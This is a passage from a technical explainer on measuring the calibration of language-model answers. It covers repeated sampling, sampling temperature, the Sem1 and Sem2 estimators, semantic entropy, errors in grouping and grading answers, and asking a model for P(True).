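For mathematics problems, the grouping function extracts the final answer from each reply with fixed rules. For most other questions, a second language model shortens each reply to its core answer and then judges whether two answers, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle", match. The second model's mistakes change the share of replies in each group, and therefore the confidence.

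Some replies don't fit into separate classes. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is certain of an answer but supports it with different facts each time. If two replies must fully imply each other to be grouped together, almost every reply gets its own class and the model looks completely uncertain.

Their alternative replaces the grouping function with a similarity score. Suppose a question asks who discovered radium, and the model replies "Marie and Pierre Curie" half of the time, "Marie Curie" 30% of the time and "Pierre Curie" 20% of the time. If naming one of the two earns half a point against the full answer, and the two single names earn nothing against each other, the expected scores are:

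- "Marie and Pierre Curie": 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.75
- "Marie Curie": 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.55
- "Pierre Curie": 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45

The system gives the first reply, with an expected score of 0.75. It is calibrated if replies with that expected score average 0.75 against the reference answers. Wang and Holmes generalize ECE to the average gap between expected and actual scores. If the score is 1 for the same class and 0 for a different one, this is the ordinary ECE. With partial credit, though, 0.75 is not the probability of being right, so a company couldn't compare it directly with a threshold based on the cost of errors.

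### Temperature and truncation

The shares estimate the model's own probabilities only if the software draws each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Most software has settings that change these probabilities, such as the temperature T. It divides every token's score before the softmax, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.90 and 0.10. As the temperature approaches 0, the software picks the most probable token every time, so all 50 replies are identical and the confidence is 1 for every question.

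Temperature acts on tokens rather than answers, so it can also change which answer is most probable. In the British India example, "Delhi" has a probability of 0.35, "Calcutta" 0.30 and "Kolkata" 0.25. For simplicity, this example assumes that each name is a single token and that the remaining 0.10 is spread thinly over many others. At temperature 1, Calcutta is the most probable answer, with 0.55 across its two names. At 0.2, Delhi is, with about 0.61, because a low temperature favours the most probable token.

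Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.75, 0.16 and 0.09. With p set to 0.9, the software drops the third and rescales the others, so the first answer's probability rises to 0.82. If the first answer had a probability of 0.92 instead, it would be the only one left, and its measured confidence would be 1.

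Sampling draws from the model's own distribution only at temperature 1 with no truncation. Nakkiran and colleagues sample at temperature 1, but two well-known studies of uncertainty used other settings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) got its best results on trivia questions at temperature 0.5, a compromise between the more accurate replies at lower temperatures and the more varied ones at higher temperatures. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used temperature 1 but truncated the distribution (top-p = 0.9, top-k = 50), and reported that its method wasn't particularly sensitive to such details.

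These choices are consistent with the case for temperature 1. Both studies relied mainly on AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration, so a setting that worked well for them may still give a misleading ECE.

A company that runs its product at a temperature of 0.5 may reasonably measure calibration at 0.5. The result describes the product at that setting, not the model's original probabilities.

### The prompt

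The same model can give different answer probabilities for the same question depending on whether the prompt asks for one word or a full explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues began every prompt with five worked examples, which show a base model what kind of reply should follow. They tested three styles: a word or short phrase, a complete sentence, and written reasoning followed by an answer. For the sentence style, they varied the structure of the examples to encourage varied wording, which makes the result depend more on how the grouping function handles different phrasings.

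Some models wrote out their reasoning even when the examples had only short answers, so for mathematics questions in the short style, the researchers excluded replies with more than 15 characters before the first line break. This is sensible for comparing styles, but the shares then estimate the probability of an answer given that the model keeps to the format. If a model ignores the format mostly on hard questions, the remaining replies could make it look more consistent than it is.

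### How many samples

An answer's measured share of the samples varies by chance in the same way as the accuracy of a bin. For MIT, which has a probability of 0.75, the standard deviation of the share is 0.14 with 10 samples, 0.06 with 50 and 0.03 with 200. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many samples.

Noise in the confidence estimate makes even a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a calibrated model's top answer has probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.7 on the other half. With 10 samples per question, all 10 replies agree on about 19% of the questions. The measured confidence for these is 1.0, but only about 88% of the answers are right, because 10 identical answers are quite common when the probability is 0.9 and occasionally occur when it is 0.7. This gap of nearly 12 points comes entirely from sampling, so it can be reduced by sampling more replies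 per question but not by adding questions to the test.

With a fixed budget, we therefore have to trade the number of questions against the number of replies per question. With 10,000 replies, we could test 1,000 questions 10 times each or 200 questions 50 times each. Ten replies give only a rough confidence for each question, while 200 questions leave only 20 in each of ten equal-count bins. As calculated earlier, with 20 questions per bin, chance alone gives a calibrated model with confidences near 0.8 an ECE of about 0.07.

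Kuhn et al. found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough, and Farquhar et al. used 10. Both groups were mostly ranking answers, which requires less precision than measuring calibration. Wang and Holmes measured calibration with 10 samples per question, so their calibration errors probably include some sampling noise. Nakkiran et al. and Wang et al. both used 50 samples.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested up to 10,000 questions per data set, so at 50 replies per question they needed up to 500,000 replies for one model and one prompt style. They name the cost of sampling as a limitation for practical use. It might still be acceptable for the insurance company. If a reply costs 1 cent, 50 replies cost 50 cents, a tenth of what the company pays an employee to answer the question.

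Grouping also takes computation, since comparing every pair among 50 replies means 1,225 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues avoid most of these by comparing each new reply with only one member of each existing class, so the four classes in the Feynman example need fewer than 200. They used a small model for this, and each comparison took less time than generating one token with the main model. Grouping can still take long. In *SENECA* (2026), a study of entropy estimation from small samples, it took about three days on a CPU, while the language model experiments took 30 to 35 GPU hours.

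### Choosing and scoring on the same samples

Even with the right temperature, the largest group's share of the samples is on average higher than the probability it estimates. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, and we draw 10 samples. They split evenly only 25% of the time. Otherwise one answer gets at least six, and we take its share as the confidence. On average the more common answer gets 6.23 of the 10 samples, so the expected confidence is 0.62 instead of 0.50.

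The bias arises because we use the same samples to choose the answer and to score it. An answer often wins partly because it happened to come up more often than expected, which also raises its estimated confidence. With 50 samples, the expected share falls to 0.56. The bias grows when the probability is spread over more answers. If ten answers have a probability of 0.1 each, the winner's expected share among 10 samples is about 0.27, nearly three times its true probability.

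If a calibrated model faced only questions with two equally likely answers, it would be right half the time, whatever the measured share. With 10 samples and a separate bin for each share, its ECE would be 0.12. The bias is negligible on questions like the Feynman one, where MIT is far ahead.

### Two estimators, Sem1 and Sem2

Wang and colleagues compare two ways of measuring an answer's share of the samples. Sem1, the usual method, finds the most frequent answer and measures its share in the same samples. Sem2 splits the samples into two blocks, finds the most frequent answer in the first, and uses that answer's share of the second as the confidence.

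In the Feynman example, suppose MIT is the answer in 19 of the first 25 replies and 18 of the other 25. Sem1 on all 50 replies gives 37/50 = 0.74, and Sem2 gives 18/25 = 0.72. Swapping the two halves changes Sem2 to 19/25 = 0.76. Wang and colleagues average Sem2 over ten random splits to avoid depending on one arbitrary split.

Sem1 is too high on average because it takes the largest share. Each answer's share is correct on average, but the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

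Sem2 avoids this because it chooses the answer using only the first block. That answer's share of the second block equals its probability on average. But the chosen answer is sometimes less probable than the model's top answer, so Sem2 underestimates the top answer's probability on average.

The next table shows both effects for questions with two possible answers. The answer is chosen from 25 samples, and Sem2 scores it with another 25.

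| True probabilities | Average Sem1 | Average Sem2 | Sem1 error | Sem2 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.581 | 0.500 | +0.081 | 0 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.590 | 0.519 | +0.040 | −0.031 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.617 | 0.569 | +0.017 | −0.031 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.748 | less than 0.001 | −0.002 |

Wang and colleagues prove that for both estimators the size of the average error is at most the smaller of

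C √(ln(2K) / 2n) and (K − 1) exp(−nΔ² / 2s)

where n is the number of samples used to choose the answer, K is the number of answer classes, Δ is the top answer's lead over the second, s is the sum of their probabilities and C is a constant. The first limit applies however close the two answers are, and it falls slowly, with the square root of n. The second falls exponentially, but only helps when the lead is large. For the Feynman question, with a lead of 0.54, four classes and 50 samples, the second limit is about 0.0015. For probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 it is 0.78, which is no help.

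The ECEs from Sem1 and Sem2 therefore both approach the ECE we would get from exact answer probabilities as the number of samples grows, provided that few questions have a probability right at the edge of a bin. At practical sample sizes, however, the theorem's bound is too loose to be of much use. For example, if the confidences are evenly spread over ten bins and off by 0.05 on average, the bound on the error in the ECE is about 3.8, even though an ECE can't be larger than 1.

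In their experiment, Wang and colleagues collected 50 replies per question from five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), PopQA (questions about lesser-known people and things) and Humanity's Last Exam. They then recomputed the ECE from subsets of 10, 20, 30 and 40 replies. On all three tests, the two ECEs moved towards a common value as the number of replies grew, Sem1's from above and Sem2's from below.

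With all 50 replies, the remaining difference between Sem1 and Sem2 was small. Pooled over the five models, their ECEs were 0.323 and 0.311 on SimpleQA, 0.556 and 0.542 on Humanity's Last Exam, and 0.340 and 0.334 on PopQA. On close questions, where the top answer led by less than 0.14, the difference was about 0.05 for most models.

### Does a lower ECE make Sem2 better?

Sem2 had the lower ECE for all 15 combinations of model and test, which Wang and colleagues present as an advantage. Sem2 may be a better measure of confidence, but it may instead underestimate the confidence of an overconfident model, making the model look better calibrated than it is.

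Suppose the model is right 30% of the time on the questions whose two answers have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, whichever answer it gives. Its true calibration error is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Sem1 gives an ECE of about 0.32, and Sem2 gives about 0.27, which is lower but further from the true error.

Now suppose the answers are right 90% of the time, so the model is underconfident. The true error is still 0.30, but the ECE is about 0.28 with Sem1 and about 0.33 with Sem2. Only the answer key has changed, yet Sem1 now has the lower ECE. We therefore can't use the size of the ECE to decide which estimator is better.

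The paper's proof that Sem2 has the lower ECE on close questions assumes an overconfident model. A second theorem shows that Sem2's ECE is closer to the true one only when the lead is very small, below about 0.09 with 50 samples and two dominant answers. Between there and a lead of about 0.2, Sem2 gets its lower ECE by moving past the true value. Above that, the two estimators are almost the same. Sem2 won all 15 comparisons, but we would expect that on overconfident models whichever estimator was more accurate.

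A better argument for Sem2 is that its average is right for somebody deciding whether to trust the answer they were given. A system that chooses from 25 samples doesn't always give the model's most probable answer. If two answers have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, it gives the less probable one about 15% of the time, so the answers it gives have an average probability of 0.569, which is exactly Sem2's average. If the model is calibrated, 56.9% of those answers are right, and Sem1's average of 0.617 is too high. Sem2 is too low only as an estimate of the top answer's probability, and the system can't identify that answer with certainty.

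Sem2 can be right on average without giving a low ECE, because the share in the second block is also noisy. With two equally likely answers and 25 samples in each block, Sem2 from a single split averages 0.50 but is typically 0.08 too high or too low. If the bins separate shares above and below 0.50, a calibrated model gets an ECE of 0.08, the same as with Sem1. Averaging over several splits reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

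A direct test would be to collect perhaps 1,000 replies to each of a few hundred questions, treat each answer's share of the replies as its true probability, and check which estimator comes closer to those probabilities from small samples. The experiment with 10 to 50 replies is a weaker test because even 50 replies is a small sample for questions whose top answers are about equally likely.

Wang and colleagues also suggest using the difference between Sem1 and Sem2 as a sign that a question is difficult, but more precisely it indicates that the top two answers are close. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a very hard question 50 times, the difference is 0.

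### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues popularized grouping by meaning with a different measure, semantic entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over answer classes:

semantic entropy = −sum over all classes c of P(c) ln P(c)

Semantic entropy is 0 if every reply means the same thing, and it increases as the replies divide into more classes of similar size. In an example from "Semantic Uncertainty" (Kuhn et al., 2023), a model asked for the capital of France replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating the three strings as different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.33.

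The original method sums string probabilities within each class, usually after length normalization. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a discrete version that uses only the share of samples in each class, and it worked about as well. For the 50 Feynman replies, with shares of 0.74, 0.22, 0.02 and 0.02, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.71.

Semantic entropy is computed from the same shares as confidence, but it isn't a probability of being right. It can exceed 1, and a higher value means less certainty. It also can't be converted into the top answer's share. Two answers with a probability of 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69, almost the same as the Feynman replies, whose top share is 0.74. If one answer has a probability of 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each, the top share is still 0.50, but the entropy is 1.84.

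We can't put semantic entropy directly into the formula for ECE. We would first have to fit a curve on graded questions that gives the accuracy at each level of entropy, and the ECE would then measure the curve as much as the model. Kuhn and colleagues used AUROC instead. They argued that a calibration measure such as the Brier score would require the total probability of every way of wording the correct answer, which they considered intractable for free text. The share of sampled replies that express the correct answer, in any wording, estimates that total.

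Semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets and found an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. Even counting the distinct answers is useful. With 10 replies per question, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.9 distinct answers when the model got a trivia question right and 3.9 when it got one wrong. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on those questions, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

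Small samples also make entropy look too low, because ten replies will often miss the rarer answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that the discrete version underestimates semantic entropy at typical sample sizes. *SENECA* points out that no unbiased estimator of entropy from counts exists in general, so a correction can reduce the bias but isn't guaranteed to remove it. A low entropy from 10 samples, like a high Sem1 share, can therefore make a model look more certain than it is.

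### Agreement is not correctness

Both the top share and semantic entropy measure only how consistent the replies are. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes replies KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, depending only on chance. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations, and repeated sampling can reveal them because the answer changes. They point out that sampling can't reveal errors a model makes every time, for example because its training data repeated a common misconception.

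A model can often repeat the same wrong answer across samples. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's most frequent answer to a SimpleQA question made up 83.5% of the samples on average, but the model was right on only 48% of the questions. Drawing more samples would estimate that share more precisely but would not bring it closer to the model's accuracy.

If the insurance company's model has learned an outdated rule about flood damage, it may give the same wrong answer in all 50 replies. The estimated confidence would then be 1.0, and the company could find the error only by checking the answer against the current policy.

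## Deciding which answers are the same and which are right

Measuring calibration for free-text answers involves comparing the model's replies with each other to group them, which determines the confidence, and grading the chosen answer against the reference answer, which determines the accuracy. Studies often use one program for both, but grouping mistakes and grading mistakes distort the ECE in different ways.

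Grouping also has to work without the answer key, which isn't available when the system is in use. Suppose a calibrated model always gives its top answer a probability of 0.75, spread over four wordings, the most common of which has 0.38. A program merges wordings only if they appear in the key's list of names for the correct answer. The measured confidence is then 0.75 on the 75% of questions the model gets right and 0.38 on the rest, where the wordings stay separate. Confidence therefore separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, giving an AUROC of 1 and an ECE of 0.28. With correct grouping, confidence would be 0.75 on every question, so the AUROC would be 0.5 and the ECE 0.

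### From exact match to a language model

Exact match counts two strings as the same only if every character agrees. It takes almost no compute and rarely merges different answers, but it treats "MIT" and "MIT." as different. In the Feynman example, it gives MIT a confidence of 0.38, the probability of the most likely string.

Normalization removes differences that seldom matter, such as capital letters, punctuation and "the", before answers are compared. This merges "M.I.T." with "MIT" and raises the confidence to 0.43, but the full name stays separate. Careless rules can also merge different answers. Deleting every full stop, for example, turns 1.5 into 15, and still leaves 1.5 and 3/2 as separate answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses 1.5 and 3/2 to show why many tests use a language model to compare answers.

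An alias list contains the known names of a person, place or organization. The fact-completion task in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* accepts any alias of a correct entity. With a complete list, the confidence in the Feynman example reaches the full 0.75. Lists miss nicknames, misspellings and recent name changes, and some short names belong on two lists. Grouping answers requires aliases for every answer the model might give, but grading requires them only for the correct ones.

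Another fast method scores the overlap between two texts and treats them as the same answer if the score is above some threshold. ROUGE-L, for instance, uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. "University of Oxford" and "University of Cambridge" share two of their three words and score 0.67, while "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" score 0. A grader using the common threshold of 0.5 would therefore get both pairs wrong, treating the first as the same answer and the second as different answers.

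The threshold for grading an answer as correct also affects how uncertainty measures rank. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, graded GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions with ROUGE-L at different thresholds. String probability had the lowest AUROC of the uncertainty measures at thresholds below 0.2 and the highest at thresholds above 0.8.

Kuhn and colleagues grouped replies by two-way entailment, which treats two replies as the same if each implies the other. A small model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another checks both directions. This method handles paraphrases that share no words, but it can separate replies when one includes extra detail. "He studied physics at MIT" implies "He studied at MIT", but the reverse isn't true, so a strict test separates them even if the question asked only for the university.

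The most flexible method is to give a language model, usually called a judge, the question and both answers and ask whether they agree. The judge can match a former name to a current one and ignore irrelevant detail. It takes more compute than a fixed rule, and its errors are harder to predict.

### The rules in two studies

Nakkiran and colleagues used Qwen3-14B-Instruct as the judge to shorten and compare replies. For shortening full sentences, they told it to expand abbreviations, write numbers as digits, put full dates in a standard format and keep only the most precise part of a location, so that "Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle". They also told it not to add missing information or correct wrong answers. For comparing two replies, they gave it both replies and the question, and it had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the replies agree.

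The location rule is convenient for most questions about cities, but it can remove the detail that distinguishes two answers. If a model divides its probability between "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine" as someone's birthplace, the rule turns both answers into "Portland", and the confidence no longer reflects the uncertainty. The rule also removes the answer when the question asks which state someone comes from.

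The mathematics prompt allows either a decimal or a fraction, and no judge compares the answers afterwards. 0.5 and 1/2 could therefore end up in different classes, unless the string clean-up makes them identical.

Wang and colleagues had gpt-5.4 sort the 50 replies to each question into classes of equivalent answers, and then graded each reply against the reference answer. They published their code, but the paper doesn't include the prompts. On SimpleQA, the replies to a question fell into about 7.5 classes on average. Some of these may be classes that gpt-5.4 should have merged, which would make the tested models look less confident than they are.

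Grading each reply separately is a useful check, because if two replies in the same class get different grades, either the grouping or the grading is wrong.

### Sameness depends on the question

Names of universities show why no rule that reads only the two answers can work:

| Two replies | Same answer to | Different answers to |
|---|---|---|
| "University of California", "UC Berkeley" | Where did this engineer get a bachelor's degree in 1890? | Which campus did this engineer attend in 1990? |
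| "Trinity College, Cambridge", "University of Cambridge" | At which university did Isaac Newton study? | At which college did Isaac Newton study? |
| "Carnegie Institute of Technology", "Carnegie Mellon University" | Where did Andy Warhol study? | What was Warhol's university called in 1949? |
| "USC", "University of Southern California" | Which university in Los Angeles did Neil Armstrong attend? | Which university has its main campus in Columbia, South Carolina? |

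In 1890 the University of California taught its undergraduates at Berkeley, so "University of California" and "Berkeley" meant the same place. A century later the university had several campuses, so "University of California" does not answer the question about the campus. For the last question in the table, "USC" is right if it stands for the University of South Carolina rather than the University of Southern California.

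The question should determine how much detail answers must share to count as the same, and it's best to fix that level of detail before looking at any replies. A researcher who chooses it afterwards can make a model look more confident by grouping answers into broader classes. When a question such as "Where was she born?" leaves the level open, the researcher has to pick one, and the calibration result holds only for that choice.

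### When pairs don't form groups

A grouping function must put each reply in exactly one class, so if A matches B and B matches C, A must also match C. Pairwise judgments don't guarantee this. For example, a judge may reasonably match "USC" with both the University of Southern California and the University of South Carolina, even though the two full names don't match each other.

Suppose 40% of replies name Southern California, 35% name South Carolina and 25% just have "USC". If a program merges everything connected by a chain of matches, all the replies end up in one class with a confidence of 1. If it compares each new reply with the first member of each existing class, and adds it to the first class that matches, the result depends on which reply comes first:

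- If "USC" comes first, both full names join it and the confidence is 1.
- If Southern California comes first, it gets the "USC" replies and wins with 0.65.
- If South Carolina comes first, it gets them and wins with 0.60.

Vague answers cause the same problem. "California" is compatible with both "Los Angeles" and "San Francisco". Requiring a fixed level of detail solves this case, because "California" doesn't answer a question about a city and can have its own class.

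Nakkiran and colleagues expand abbreviations before comparing replies, which requires choosing one meaning for "USC", perhaps the wrong one. A judge that sorts the whole list of replies at once can't produce overlapping classes, but its result may still depend on the order of the list.

### Questions with several right answers

Some questions have several different correct answers. Richard Feynman, Julian Schwinger and Shin'ichirō Tomonaga shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics. A model asked to name one winner might answer Feynman with probability 0.40, Schwinger with 0.35 and Tomonaga with 0.25. All three answers are correct, but the most likely one has a probability of only 0.40, which is the model's confidence. Over many questions like this, the model would look underconfident by 0.60.

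The result also depends on the answer key. If the key lists only one of the three correct answers to each such question, and the model's top answer matches it 40% of the time, the measured accuracy is 0.40 and the ECE is 0. The model's confidence is then perfectly calibrated to how often its answer matches the key, but the grader marks 60% of its correct answers wrong.

When a question has several acceptable answers, adding up their probabilities doesn't help, because you need the answer key to know which answers are acceptable. The total is just the share of replies that are right. It is safer to reword the question so that it has one answer, for example by asking for all three winners, or to report these questions separately.

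Ambiguous questions have a similar effect, since each reading may have its own answer. They are also harder to grade. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026), two people graded the same model's answers to trivia and ambiguous questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88 for the trivia questions and 0.75 for the ambiguous ones. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

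### What the errors do to ECE

Suppose a calibrated model gives answers with a confidence of 0.8, and the grader rejects 10% of the correct ones because the key lacks the name the model used. Only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the answers count as right, so the model appears overconfident by 0.08. In general, if the grader accepts a fraction s of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, then

measured accuracy = s × true accuracy + f × (1 − true accuracy)

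The next table applies this to a calibrated model at four levels of confidence.

| Confidence and true accuracy | Grader rejects 10% of right answers | Grader accepts 10% of wrong answers | Grader does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.955 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

A strict grader, which rejects some right answers, makes the model look overconfident, mostly at high confidence, where there are more right answers to reject. A lenient grader, which accepts some wrong answers, makes the model look underconfident, mostly at low confidence. A grader that makes both kinds of mistake makes a calibrated model look overconfident at high confidence and underconfident at low confidence, which is easy to mistake for a property of the model. Testing more questions doesn't reduce these errors.

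Grouping errors change the confidence. Suppose a model gives one answer in two wordings, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a different answer with probability 0.2. The first answer has a total probability of 0.8 and is right on 80% of such questions, so the model is calibrated.

| Grouping | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Splits the two wordings | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
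| Merges both answers | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In this example, a single grouping error has a larger effect than a grader that rejects a tenth of the right answers.

If the same judge both groups the answers and grades them, its mistakes can cancel out and hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives the University of Southern California a probability of 0.55 and the University of South Carolina 0.40, but the first is right on only 30% of these questions and the second on 65%. The model is overconfident in its top answer by 0.25. A judge that can't tell the two apart puts them in one class with a confidence of 0.95, and accepts either name when the other is the reference. The measured accuracy is also 0.95, so the ECE is 0. With a separate grader that distinguishes the two universities, the confidence would still be 0.95 but the accuracy would be 30%, which would make the error obvious.

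Grading errors could plausibly explain a calibration gap of 0.05, but not the largest published gaps, such as the one Wang and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA. For that model to be calibrated overall, the grader would have had to mark 42% of its correct answers wrong.

### How accurate are automatic graders?

Few researchers check whether automatic grades agree with human ones. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published from 2020 to 2026. In 61 of them a program graded the answers, and only 14 of those compared its grades with people's. The most common grader was a language model, used in 26 papers, but 19 still used word overlap and 14 used exact or approximate matching.

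*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for using language models as judges. Four people graded each of 450 answers, and the study compared their grades with the results of seven automatic methods. Of the seven, language-model judges agreed most closely with people. Several overlap and similarity scores did poorly, partly because the best threshold varied between data sets.

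Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared GPT-4o's grading of 200 answers with that of two people. GPT-4o agreed with one person on 93% of the answers and with the other on 90%, while the two people agreed with each other on 93%. Where the people agreed, GPT-4o gave the same verdict 94.6% of the time, differing on about 10 answers. The same people approved 97.5% and 96.5% of its groupings.

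By this test, GPT-4o agrees with people nearly as often as they agree with each other. But if all 10 disagreements were correct answers that GPT-4o rejected, they would lower the measured accuracy by about 5 points, which is more than the ECE of some well-calibrated models. The test covered short factual answers, which are relatively easy to compare. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence that language-model judges make mistakes even in mathematics, sometimes accepting long answers that are wrong.

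Random grading errors harm AUROC less than they harm ECE. Santilli and colleagues show that errors unrelated to the uncertainty measure don't systematically favour one measure over another, though they can pull AUROC towards 0.5. For example, if a random tenth of the answers marked right are wrong, and a random tenth of those marked wrong are right, an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.82 and one of 0.60 falls to 0.58, so the better measure still scores higher.

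Grading errors that correlate with an uncertainty measure can change how measures rank. Long replies tend to have low string probabilities, and they also get low ROUGE-L scores even when they are correct. String probability then seems to detect errors, but both numbers mostly reflect length. In the experiments by Santilli and colleagues, counting the words or characters in a reply was a competitive measure of uncertainty under overlap-based grading but came last when language models judged the replies.

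The same bias can make ECE misleadingly low. If a correct sentence has a string probability of 0.05, its confidence is far too low, but a grader that wrongly rejects such sentences makes that confidence look about right.

To test how much the grader matters, Ilia and Aziz ranked seven uncertainty measures by AUROC on 12 combinations of model and question set, once with human grades and once with each automatic grader. The measure that ranked first under human grading had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 with good automatic graders. With bad ones, its average rank was 4.4 or worse in nine of the 12 combinations.

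Part of this fall is unavoidable, because a measure in first place can only move down, and each ranking used just 100 answers. But the best measure stayed near the top when good graders marked the same answers, so the quality of the grading also matters.

### Confidence under changes of wording

Even with perfect grouping and grading, a method may give different confidences to two wordings of one answer. String probability does this by definition. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models, with 1,000 test questions from each of four data sets. They measured three properties:

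- Robustness is how little the confidence changes when the instruction changes, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They used ten instructions and kept only those that led to an equivalent answer.
- Stability is how little the confidence varies among equivalent answers. They sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 and looked at the largest group.
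- Sensitivity is how much more the confidence differs between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest.

Robustness and stability are 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidences, so a method that always gives the same confidence gets 1 on both. Averaged over the models, robustness was between 0.86 and 0.99 for every method and data set, and stability was between 0.89 and 1.00. Sensitivity was only between 0.00 and 0.28.

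The high scores are less reassuring than they look. For the 37 MIT replies in the Feynman example, string probability ranges from 0.05 to 0.38, but its stability is still 0.89 because most of the replies use one of the two most common wordings. The robustness score also leaves out the instructions that changed the answer, which were 36% of the total on PopQA.

Low sensitivity means that a method gives nearly the same confidence to different answers. The extreme case is P(IK), a small classifier that estimates from the question alone whether the model knows the answer, so it would give the answers "MIT" and "Princeton" the same confidence. It had a stability of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 0.00 on all four data sets. It was still fairly well calibrated on two of them, with an ECE of 0.06 on SciQ and 0.08 on PopQA.

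A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows how this is possible. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty, which set the chance that each of its ten answers was right, and used that chance as the confidence for all ten. The ECE was 0.01 and the AUROC 0.83, although the confidence contained no information about which of the ten answers was right. The insurance company could use confidence like this to decide which questions to send to an employee, but not to choose between two answers to the same question.

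Two different answers can be equally likely, so more sensitivity isn't always better. A more useful test is whether confidence differs more when one answer is right and the other is wrong. In those cases, the sensitivity of P(True), the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct, rose from 0.23 to 0.35. The sensitivity of the confidence that models wrote out barely changed, from 0.084 to 0.089.

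Xia and colleagues left out methods based on repeated sampling, because their tests already require several samples. If the grouping is correct, every wording in a class has the same confidence, so an answer's share of the samples is perfectly stable. Its stability therefore depends on the grouping function.

### An audit of grouping and grading

A researcher can check both steps with a few hundred human judgments:

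1. Before sampling any replies, write down the level of detail each question asks for and whether it has more than one right answer. Record the judge's exact version and prompts.
2. Test the judge on pairs with a known result, including former names, abbreviations, colleges within universities and different institutions with similar names.
3. Draw about 200 graded answers from across the range of confidence. Have two people grade them without access to the judge's verdicts or the model's confidences, and report how often the two agree.
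4. Count the right answers that the judge rejected and the wrong ones it accepted, separately for high and low confidence. With s and f as defined above, the corrected accuracy is (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f). A measured accuracy of 0.72 with s = 0.9 and f = 0 becomes 0.80. If 160 of the 200 answers are right and the judge rejects 16 of them, the uncertainty in s alone leaves a range of roughly 0.78 to 0.82.
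5. For grouping, have people compare replies within the largest class, and replies from the largest class with those from the second largest. Random pairs are less useful because most are obviously the same or obviously different.
6. Shuffle the replies and group them again. Look for inconsistent triples like the one with "USC", and for classes whose members received different grades.
7. Repeat the grouping and grading with a judge from another developer, then recompute the ECE. This matters most when the judge is also one of the models in the test, as gpt-5.4 was in the study by Wang and colleagues.
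8. Report how many questions dropped out and compare models only on the questions they share. In that study, the results for Humanity's Last Exam covered 2,128 questions for gpt-5.4 but 1,486 for Claude Opus 4.6.

If the ECE changes by 0.03 between two reasonable judges, a difference of 0.02 between two models isn't enough to rank them.

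## Asking the model how sure it is

Repeated sampling takes dozens of replies and a way to group them. Asking the model whether a single answer is right takes less computation, but it estimates the probability that the answer is correct, not how often the model gives it. The two should differ when a question has several right answers. In the earlier Nobel Prize example, the model outputs Feynman only 40% of the time, but it should assign a probability close to 100% to Feynman being correct.

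### The probability of "True"

Kadavath and colleagues sample an answer and then put it into a second prompt, like this one:

```
Question: Where did Richard Feynman take his first degree?
Proposed answer: MIT
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

If the model gives "A" (true) a probability of 0.72 and "B" (false) 0.08, its confidence, called P(True), is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. To compute ECE, we pair P(True) with the verdict on whether that same answer is correct. We don't sum over wordings, because the prompt contains one wording of the answer and the model chooses between only two replies.

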